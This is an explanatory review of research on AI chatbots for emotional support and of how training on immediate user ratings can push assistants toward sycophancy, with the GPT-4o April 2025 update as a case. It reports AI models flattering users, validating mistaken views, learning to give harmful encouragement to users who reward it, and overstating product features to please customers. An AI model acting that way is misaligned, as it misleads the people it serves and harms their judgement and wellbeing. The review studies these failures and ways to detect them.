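| Affirmations of something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots reassured users eight times as often as the therapists did, partly because they wrote more than three times as much. Per 100 words, they reassured about twice as often and made about a third fewer suggestions. The therapists asked for more detail roughly seven times as often per 100 words, so length does not explain why the chatbots asked less.

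The therapists also read conversations from three of the chatbots and praised them for validating the user's feelings well. Their main complaint was that the chatbots gave advice, whereas therapy is "inquiry rather than advice". They found the chatbots too directive about the family quarrel and not directive enough in the suicidal crisis, where only three of the seven gave a phone number.

The study could not show whether the chatbots' questions led to better advice, because the user's messages were fixed in advance and nobody answered the questions. The chatbots also date from May 2024, and newer ones may ask more.

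In newer studies, some AI models still offer comfort without much therapy. In an example from *TherapyGym* (2026), a patient says that people don't listen to her and that she always expects something awful to happen. The model tells her that she deserves to feel heard and isn't alone. According to the annotations, the reply is warm but sets no agenda and does not explore what she believes. A cognitive therapist would probably ask what awful thing she expects and how often it has happened.

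Three practitioners who read simulated conversations of this kind for *TherapyProbe* (2026) rated them concerning, with an average severity of 3.8 out of 5. One said that a client who vents without learning to see things differently is "practicing hopelessness". The researchers had picked these conversations as failures, so the ratings do not show how common the problem is. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) offers a score from 1 to 10 for how far a chatbot joins in cycles of avoidance or reassurance. A chatbot that kept telling the man with the stove that he was completely safe would score near 10.

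*MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in complete psychiatric consultations with simulated patients. The experts scored higher for professional interviewing (4.25, compared with 3.72 for the best models), but the best models scored higher for expressed empathy (2.16 compared with 1.22) and appropriate treatment (3.48 compared with 2.96). On the objective measures of clinical competence, the experts scored an average of 37 percentage points higher than the strongest medical model. As in the scripted conversations, the models sounded more caring than the clinicians but were worse at finding out what was wrong.

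Clinicians often disagree about whole conversations. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), three clinicians rated chatbots' conversations with teenagers, and their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though they had met to align their standards. Agreement on single answers in CounselBench was higher, at 0.72 to 0.83, though the two studies used different criteria.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) shows why experts can differ. One of its three experts penalised only replies that put the user in danger. The second also marked down safe replies that might discourage someone from seeking more help, and the third expected replies to acknowledge their cultural assumptions. An average of their scores would not match the judgement of any of them. The 22 experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) also disagreed about how well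 AI models repaired tension with a client.

### AI support that people choose

Most of these raters were judging support meant for someone else. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) reported on people seeking support for themselves. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. About two thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to an AI or a human partner, told them which they had, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covered 944 people.

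Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it reported more empathy and enjoyment, and a stronger wish to continue, than those who got a person. Among people who had chosen a person, the AI had no significant advantage on these three measures. But satisfaction did not fit the paper's title. The table shows how much higher each group's average satisfaction was than that of people who chose and got a person, based on the differences Shi and colleagues report.

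| | Talked to the AI | Talked to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI (616 people) | 1.30 points | 0.08 points |
| Chose a person (328 people) | 0.52 points | 0 points |

Even people who had wanted to talk to a person were more satisfied with the AI, though this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments. On average, talking to the AI rather than a person raised satisfaction by 0.87 points. Getting the preferred partner raised it by 0.35 points, calculated with the formula used in trials of therapy preferences. It is therefore fair to say that the AI was more satisfying when chosen, but too strong to say that it was more satisfying only when chosen.

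The experiments also cannot show that choosing the AI made it seem better, because people who chose it already thought more highly of it. For instance, they saw it as less judgmental than a person. An AI judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, which suggests that the difference lay in how people perceived the replies. The human partners were untrained strangers, so the experiments did not compare the AI with a friend or a therapist.

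A five-minute conversation changed many people's preference for the next one. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

A longer study with OpenAI found a smaller shift. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for 28 days, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (they could choose both). The share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to discuss personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to discuss anything, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics. The analysis left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, many because they had not completed the daily tasks or surveys, and those people may have liked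 ChatGPT less.

People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards. The validation may have drawn them to AI, or people who already trusted ChatGPT may have told it more about their feelings and so received more validation.

The ratings in these studies don't measure whether anyone recovered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an answer people rate poorly may still have more therapeutic value. The panic client might give a reassuring AI top marks after five minutes and plan to use it again, but still be unable to get on the bus the next morning.

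## What training on immediate ratings does to an assistant

If the panic client gives a reassuring reply the highest rating, that rating changes the AI only when the developer pools it with many others and trains the model on them. The training then affects what the model writes to everyone.

### From a rating to a changed model

Suppose she is at the bus stop with a pounding heart and asks an AI assistant whether she should get on. It offers two replies and asks which she prefers. In the first, it tells her she is safe and could take a taxi today. In the second, it asks what she expects to happen if she rides for one stop. She chooses the reply that suggests a taxi.

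Choices like hers go into training the model that predicts people's preferences. It gives each reply a score, and a standard formula turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that people choose reply A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A. If 90% actually do, training widens the gap between the scores to about 2.2. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one reply, but a developer can still train a model to favour the kinds of replies that get a thumbs-up.

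The developer then trains the assistant itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them using its reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. One common method compares each reply with the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (reply's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

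If four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the fourth more likely and the first two less likely. If the fourth suggests a taxi, the assistant will suggest taxis slightly more often to her and to other people who are afraid of buses. The calculation does not include whether she took the bus the following week.

User ratings are usually only one of several reward signals. OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow its published rules for how its models should behave. The weight it gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

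### Paid raters, users and AI judges

Paid raters follow instructions and usually judge replies to requests they did not write, while users judge replies to their own problems and do it for free. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that users may like having their views confirmed, may not know what the AI did out of sight, and may rate a reply long before any harm appears. Paid raters share some of these limits.

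Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes an influential study by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters, and models trained on their choices, often preferred sycophantic replies to truthful corrections.

A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), finds a weaker preference for agreement. It used an AI grader to score how much each reply in three large collections of human choices agreed with the user.

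| Who chose | Chosen reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers, imagining the request was theirs | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Users of a public site for comparing AI models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Raters in five countries, recruited for their varied values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People often chose the more agreeable reply when the user was right, which is reasonable, but the same preference is worrying when the user was wrong. When users of the comparison site judged replies to mistaken claims about morals or relationships, they chose the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 3.4 points for the crowdworkers, and the raters in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. The results therefore depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

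AI judges that supply training ratings can introduce sycophancy even if no human prefers it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention agreeing with users, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model on criteria for 20 such values, and other copies on criteria for the opposite values.

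After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages and the second group with 36.9%. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps, and by the end the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause trouble, and 20 random values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that an AI judge can make a model more sycophantic, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

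### How a good guide becomes a bad target

A rating can be a fair guide to which existing replies help people and still be a bad thing to maximise. In an invented example, each reply has a usefulness, u, and a comfort, c. Across the replies a developer has collected, the two vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Comfort strongly affects the rating but slightly reduces the lasting benefit, perhaps because a comforted user puts off practising:

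rating = u + 2c

lasting benefit = u − 0.2c

The covariance of rating and benefit is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, √5 and √1.04, gives a correlation of 0.26, close to the one between alliance and outcome in therapy. A developer who checked would find that each extra rating point goes with 0.12 more benefit on average. Showing users the best-rated of these existing replies would help them somewhat.

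Training goes further because it can produce replies unlike any in the collection. Making replies more useful is hard because it requires more knowledge or better reasoning, but adding a kind sentence is easy. Suppose training can raise u only to 1 but c to 10.

| | Usefulness | Comfort | Rating | Lasting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early in training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
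| Later | 1 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| At the end | 1 | 10 | 21 | −1 |

The rating rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the rating would see steady progress. The benefit rises at first, falls back to zero by the third stage, and ends below where it started. Someone who extended the trend in the old data would have predicted a benefit of 0.12 × 21, or about 2.5.

The old correlation was real, but it came from replies in which comfort rarely went above 2 or 3, so it contained no information about replies with a comfort of 10. A therapist who gradually comes to do whatever relieves her client could go wrong in the same way, though she has only her own clients to learn from.

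This result depends on the numbers in the example. If comfort added 0.2 to the benefit instead of subtracting it, the final benefit would be 3, and training on ratings would have worked well. Studies of therapy sessions do not show that comfort is harmful on average, although repeated reassurance can be. Ratings might also stop rising once users tire of flattery. The example therefore shows only that training on ratings could harm people despite a positive correlation in existing data.

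### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

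OpenAI gave two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

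One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

In the invented example, a small increase in the weight on ratings can be enough to make training favor comfort. Suppose the primary signal is u − c because it penalizes flattery. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward and the primary signal 70%, the total is u − 0.1c, so adding comfort lowers the reward. If the share of ratings rises to 40%, the total becomes u + 0.2c, and adding comfort raises it. OpenAI's accounts do not include its actual weights or how much each change contributed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem.

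Before release, the model looked good on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new model and the company compares their responses with other users'. These users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, so they were likely to miss the same problems as the signal OpenAI had just added.

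Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Ratings of sycophantic advice, and its effects

OpenAI's accounts do not measure what the update did to anyone's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rated sycophantic advice and how it affected them. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. When users of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

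The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined having a conflict and read an AI-written reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies in points on a seven-point scale.

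| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, author's identity varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A developer who trained on the measures in the first two rows would make the model more sycophantic and its users more convinced that they were right. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

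The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, no independent judge assessed who was at fault, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The researchers measured what people intended or wrote straight afterwards, not whether they made up with anyone.

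In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with an AI. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but this milder result suggests that part of the gap in their experiments came from the critical AI making people more apologetic.

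People still tended to prefer the sycophantic AI. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

In another of the team's experiments, 391 people rated different kinds of support separately. They rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel valued (d = 0.73), but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). A single score would have hidden this difference, just as it would hide the difference between a therapy session's depth and its smoothness. A developer who asked only which AI people wanted to keep talking to would have learned that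 they preferred the sycophantic one, but not that they rated its advice about the same.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the choice with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their first leaning. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and people made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected the gap to grow.

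When the economists made the AI even more sycophantic, the shrinkage almost disappeared. Sycophancy did push people towards their first leanings, but in the ordinary version the useful information outweighed that effect. Participants also rated the more sycophantic version lower, by 0.07 points out of 5 for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. People may therefore like validation only up to a point, which would stop training from pushing comfort as far as it does in the invented example.

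These results may be compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Someone deciding how to invest has less pride at stake than someone who has just quarrelled with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann also made an already sycophantic model more sycophantic, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that expressed disapproval.

None of these experiments trained a model on its users' ratings. Williams and colleagues did so in 2024, but with users simulated by another AI model. They designed the feedback so that some of these users would reward harmful replies. The trained model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while treating the rest normally, even when they made up only 2% of users. Common tests for sycophancy often did not detect the change. Because the users were simulated and the model was small by today's standards, the study is evidence that such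 training can produce harmful behavior, but not that commercial training has done so.

### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

Sycophancy varies widely between models and between tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including several released in 2026, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The least sycophantic model agreed without justification 0.18% of the time, and the most sycophantic did so 47.88% of the time. These are not rates for ordinary conversations, because every message was designed to produce this behavior. The AI grader also disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample, so it cannot measure the lowest rates precisely.

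The models gave in most to people who seemed closed to disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for people who seemed open to it. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points, and all 14 models became more sycophantic, by between 0.3 and 21.4 points. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the profiles were invented and tidier than a real assistant's memory.

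Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening questions to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the researchers found no clear increase in this imbalance among models released since 2024. Their measure counts supporting arguments even when they are good, so a model could look sycophantic on it and still do well on the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

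Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses an automated audit that scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology from 1 to 10, where lower is better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 over roughly 4,000 test investigations and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, but Anthropic tested its own models by its own definition.

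### The case for keeping ratings

Ratings reveal failures that developers would otherwise miss. OpenAI defended its use of thumbs ratings by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the assistant sends the panic client to the wrong bus stop, she will find out within minutes and may be the only person who does.

Ratings can also reward real improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful and enjoyable than the older GPT-4o, and more of them wanted to use it again. They also slightly disliked extra sycophancy, so a developer who followed their ratings would have chosen the newer model and avoided adding flattery. In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied, much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right. A developer who discarded the ratings would lose this information and could end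 up with a model that disagrees with users without good reason.

On this view, the remedy is to keep the ratings and balance them with other signals. OpenAI says its primary signal provided that balance before April 2025. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users like it.

The weakness of this defence is that OpenAI already had other signals in April 2025, as well as evaluations and expert testers. Only some of the testers noticed a problem, and the company gave more weight to users' approval. Other signals can offset the influence of ratings only if at least one measures what the ratings miss and the developer is willing to act on it when users are happy.

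## Users' wellbeing after weeks of use, and other signals to train on

Users rate a reply within seconds, so developers have to follow them for much longer to learn what the rating doesn't capture. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that did this with 3,534 British adults. In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the smaller one, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

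### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

The researchers wanted versions of one model that differed only in how strongly they encouraged friendship with the user. They used a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal calculations as it wrote. Adding it made the model joke, claim feelings and experiences of its own, and show more interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers did each at full and half strength, which gave five versions including the unaltered model. They randomly assigned each person one version and a topic to discuss, either their emotional life or British policy debates.

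After each conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Once a week they also answered questions about their attachment to it. The table shows how much higher the two warmer versions scored than the two colder ones.

| Question | Warmer versions' lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| Likeable, average over the month | 5.4 |
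| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The warmer versions' lead in engagingness shrank because people slowly tired of them and came to like the colder ones more. A developer who tested the versions for one day would overestimate how much users would prefer warmth a month later. But testing for the full month would not have changed which versions the developer chose, because the warmer ones were still ahead at the end. Asking users about helpfulness would have made more difference, since the warmer versions had no clear lead in helpfulness at any point in the month.

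Attachment grew in one respect and weakened in another. Each week, people felt sadder that the conversations were over, and this sadness rose faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the model. But as the weeks passed, they also felt less understood, and this decline was also faster with the warmer versions.

About 23% of people grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. But the pattern is based only on ratings, so someone who was slightly bored in week three and sorry to say goodbye in week four could show it without being dependent.

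The warmer versions had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into two scores. The warmer and colder groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average benefit from warmth.

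It is less certain whether daily use itself helps. Everyone in the larger trial used the AI, so the researchers had to compare them with people in the smaller trial, and they had not assigned people to the two trials at random. People who discussed their emotions for a month were no better off than people who had a single session, while those who debated policy had slightly better emotional health. The paper's claim that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" is therefore well supported for warmth, but not for AI use in general.

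People liked the half-strength warm version best and found the full-strength one less appealing. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users dislike extra flattery, and suggests that training on ratings would make a model warmer only up to a point. But attachment was also highest at half strength, so that point would not necessarily be harmless.

### Acting on an AI's advice

Many users act on advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. The model also gave advice in the hobby conversations, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed it.

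Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue reported slightly lower wellbeing than the hobby group. By the follow-up, within three weeks, the difference had disappeared. A developer who measured wellbeing only on the day would have missed this change and concluded that the conversations about hobbies did more good.

The paper's title goes on to say that the advice "does not improve their well-being". More exactly, the advice improved wellbeing no more than talking about hobbies did. The trial had no group that went without a conversation. Most participants also raised fairly minor issues, so there may have been little to improve.

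At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice people had followed had made them feel better. The two groups gave similar answers, which matched their similar wellbeing scores. This is modest evidence that delayed ratings can fairly compare two kinds of conversation. The ratings were less informative about the advice itself. People who said they had followed it gave ratings about one point higher out of five, and the gap was the same for advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who follow advice are more ready to change, or more eager to report good news.

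### Chatbots built for treatment

Chatbots designed to treat particular problems are more like therapy than general assistants are. He, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 32 randomised trials with 6,089 people in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*. At the end of treatment, users had improved more than comparison groups in both depression and anxiety, by 0.29 standard deviations each. At later follow-ups, the effect on depression had shrunk to 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.26) and the effect on anxiety to 0.08, which could be due to chance.

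Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, cite the same meta-analysis as finding no significant long-term effect on either problem, although it found a lasting effect on depression. In their own study, 19 people used an AI companion for 14 days and rated its guidance as more helpful over time. Without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the companion caused any change in how they felt.

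The 32 trials are a poor guide to current assistants. The researchers searched for trials only up to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and ten of the trials used virtual reality characters or avatars instead of ordinary chatbots. More than half of the 32 had no follow-up. Of the 17 studies that reported on acceptability and usability, 14 found them good. If users rate nearly every chatbot well, a health service cannot use those ratings to tell which ones work.

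*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), one of the best-known trials, tested the chatbot Woebot with 70 students and examined both users' opinions and their symptoms. The team included staff from the company that makes Woebot. After two weeks, depression had fallen more among Woebot users than among students who received a self-help e-book (d = 0.44), according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*.

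Benefits can also appear over longer periods. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a semester-long randomised trial of the wellbeing app Flourish. Positive mood improved more and loneliness fell more among people given the app than in the control group. The analysis included everyone, however much they used the app, so these results do not come only from keen users.

Weeks of talking to an AI can therefore help people, at least when its developers design it for that purpose. But these results compare whole groups, so they do not show whether the users who liked a chatbot most also improved most. A developer would need to know that before training on their ratings.

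### Delayed ratings

Suppose the panic client asks an assistant every morning whether she should take the bus, and it tells her she is safe and could take a taxi. Three weeks later, the developer asks whether the advice helped. She might realise that she has not taken a bus since the conversations began. If she does, her delayed rating could reveal that the advice comforted her without helping her take the bus.

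She might instead give the advice credit it doesn't deserve, as some of the Melbourne mothers may have done with debriefing six months after the birth. She may also have had 20 other conversations with the assistant by then and be unable to say which one helped. And her opinion may have changed just because she is used to the assistant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI over five days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than its access to their personal information did.

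The main drawbacks are delay and missing answers. Many users will ignore a survey about last month's conversation, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. A developer would also need about 6,300 people to answer in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant. A large company could survey that many people when deciding which version to release, but not for every pair of responses it wants to compare in training.

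### Ratings after seeing the consequences

A developer could avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this hindsight simulation in *RLHS*. Their main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to rely on what the assistant said. An AI model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and rated the service either immediately or after seeing how the purchase turned out.

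The researchers scored the real result separately. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the cheapest one costs £800.

| What the customer does | Real benefit |
|---|---|
| Buys the cheapest 8K set | 1 |
| Pays £1,000 for another 8K set | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys a set without 8K | −1 |

When Liang and colleagues trained the assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. When they trained it on ratings given after the simulated outcome, both rose. In one example, no available television had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on later ratings said truthfully that none did. The researchers report similar improvements in a study with real people.

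Overselling no longer improves the assistant's rating under this method, because the simulated customer finds out what the television can do before rating the assistant. But the simulation must be accurate. The simulator can check a table of features to see whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has to predict whether the panic client will ride the bus next week. If it wrongly predicts that reassured people soon go back to riding buses, training will reward reassurance.

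Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation give the assistant no reason to deceive users, because the simulator does not depend on what the assistant told them. That may be right, but an honest assistant could still learn to give bad advice if the simulator models anxiety incorrectly. The method also requires extra computing for each simulated outcome, and someone has to check the simulations against real outcomes.

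### Clinicians' reviews

A clinician who read a month of the panic client's conversations would probably notice the daily reassurance. She could also notice that the assistant never asked a particular question, an omission the user could not be expected to spot. Such reviews are expensive and slow, and users would have to let strangers read some of their most private conversations.

Clinicians can also disagree with one another, and their overall scores can hide a fault. In the 2025 study *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI-written advice with the most popular advice on Reddit. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. A developer who asked experts only which advice was best would have chosen GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew. Experts are more useful when they score particular faults separately.

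Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest scoring each reply, as a substitute, on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or offering support without endorsing everything the user says. A developer can measure these features immediately, but someone must first show that replies with them leave people better off.

### Brief wellbeing questionnaires

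The assistant could ask a few standard questions each month about mood, anxiety and daily life. The answers might reveal a slow decline that no single conversation shows. They could also reveal harm that users don't blame on the assistant, because users wouldn't have to say what caused the change.

For the same reason, the answers are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of participants reported clearly worse depression or anxiety at follow-up, and the rate was about the same for people who had discussed hobbies. A developer who saw only the users who had asked for personal advice might blame the advice for a decline that would have happened anyway.

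A general questionnaire can also miss what matters to a particular user. For the panic client, the developer would need to ask about bus journeys as well as anxiety. *Effectiveness of Conversational Agents on Patient-Reported Outcomes in Chronic Pain Management*, a meta-analysis, found that chatbots reduced pain, anxiety and depression but had no significant effect on general wellbeing. The wellbeing estimate was very imprecise, so the analysis may have missed a benefit.

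Collecting health information from millions of people seriously intrudes on their privacy. If developers use the questionnaire scores as a reward signal, an assistant might also learn to influence the answers, for example by cheering users up just before they respond.

Time spent with an assistant is much easier to measure than users' wellbeing, but a poor substitute for it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Heavier users reported higher wellbeing overall, while people who used the site mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship there, so the survey does not show that using the site this way harmed them. But a developer who counted hours would treat both kinds of use as equally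 successful.

### Rules that ratings cannot override

Some replies are dangerous enough that a developer should block them even if users like them. Luettgau and colleagues built a filter for such replies. They had doctors, mental health clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade examples of advice, then trained a small AI model to predict the grades. During the trial, the filter checked every message, and GPT-4o had to rewrite any that were flagged as harmful.

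When the researchers later reviewed the flagged messages, they found that 0.09% of all the AI's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. Telling GPT-4o to follow safe practice made no clear difference to how often it wrote harmful advice, but there were so few cases that the trial could easily have missed a difference.

Such rules need experts to write and update them, and when harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. If 0.09% of messages were harmful, a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of safe messages would block about 11 of them for every harmful message it caught. Rules for single messages also miss harm that builds up through repetition, such as the panic client's daily reassurance. A rule against repeating reassurance might catch this, but it could also stop the assistant from answering someone who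 had forgotten what it said.

### Who decides what is good for a user?

Every alternative to users' ratings gives someone else a say in what counts as a good reply. Anderson and colleagues think companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it. For tasks such as summarising and coding, the researchers still think it is reasonable to train on immediate preferences.

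They reply to four objections, which they state themselves:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Most people want an assistant that follows their preferences, and would find one that promotes wellbeing preachy or intrusive | The new mode would be optional |
| Measuring long-term wellbeing is unreliable and threatens privacy | Companies should collect little and ask permission, and the engagement figures they use now also shape people's lives |
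| Someone would be imposing their values on users | Users choose the mode, see the reasons for any objection and can overrule it |
| Companies could change the product's design and leave the training alone | A model trained to please would keep working against the design |

Some evidence supports the last reply. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users asked a model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. Models whose manner was set by written instructions changed a lot, whereas those controlled by a steering vector changed little. A coach created only by instructions might therefore start reassuring the panic client as soon as the client asked.

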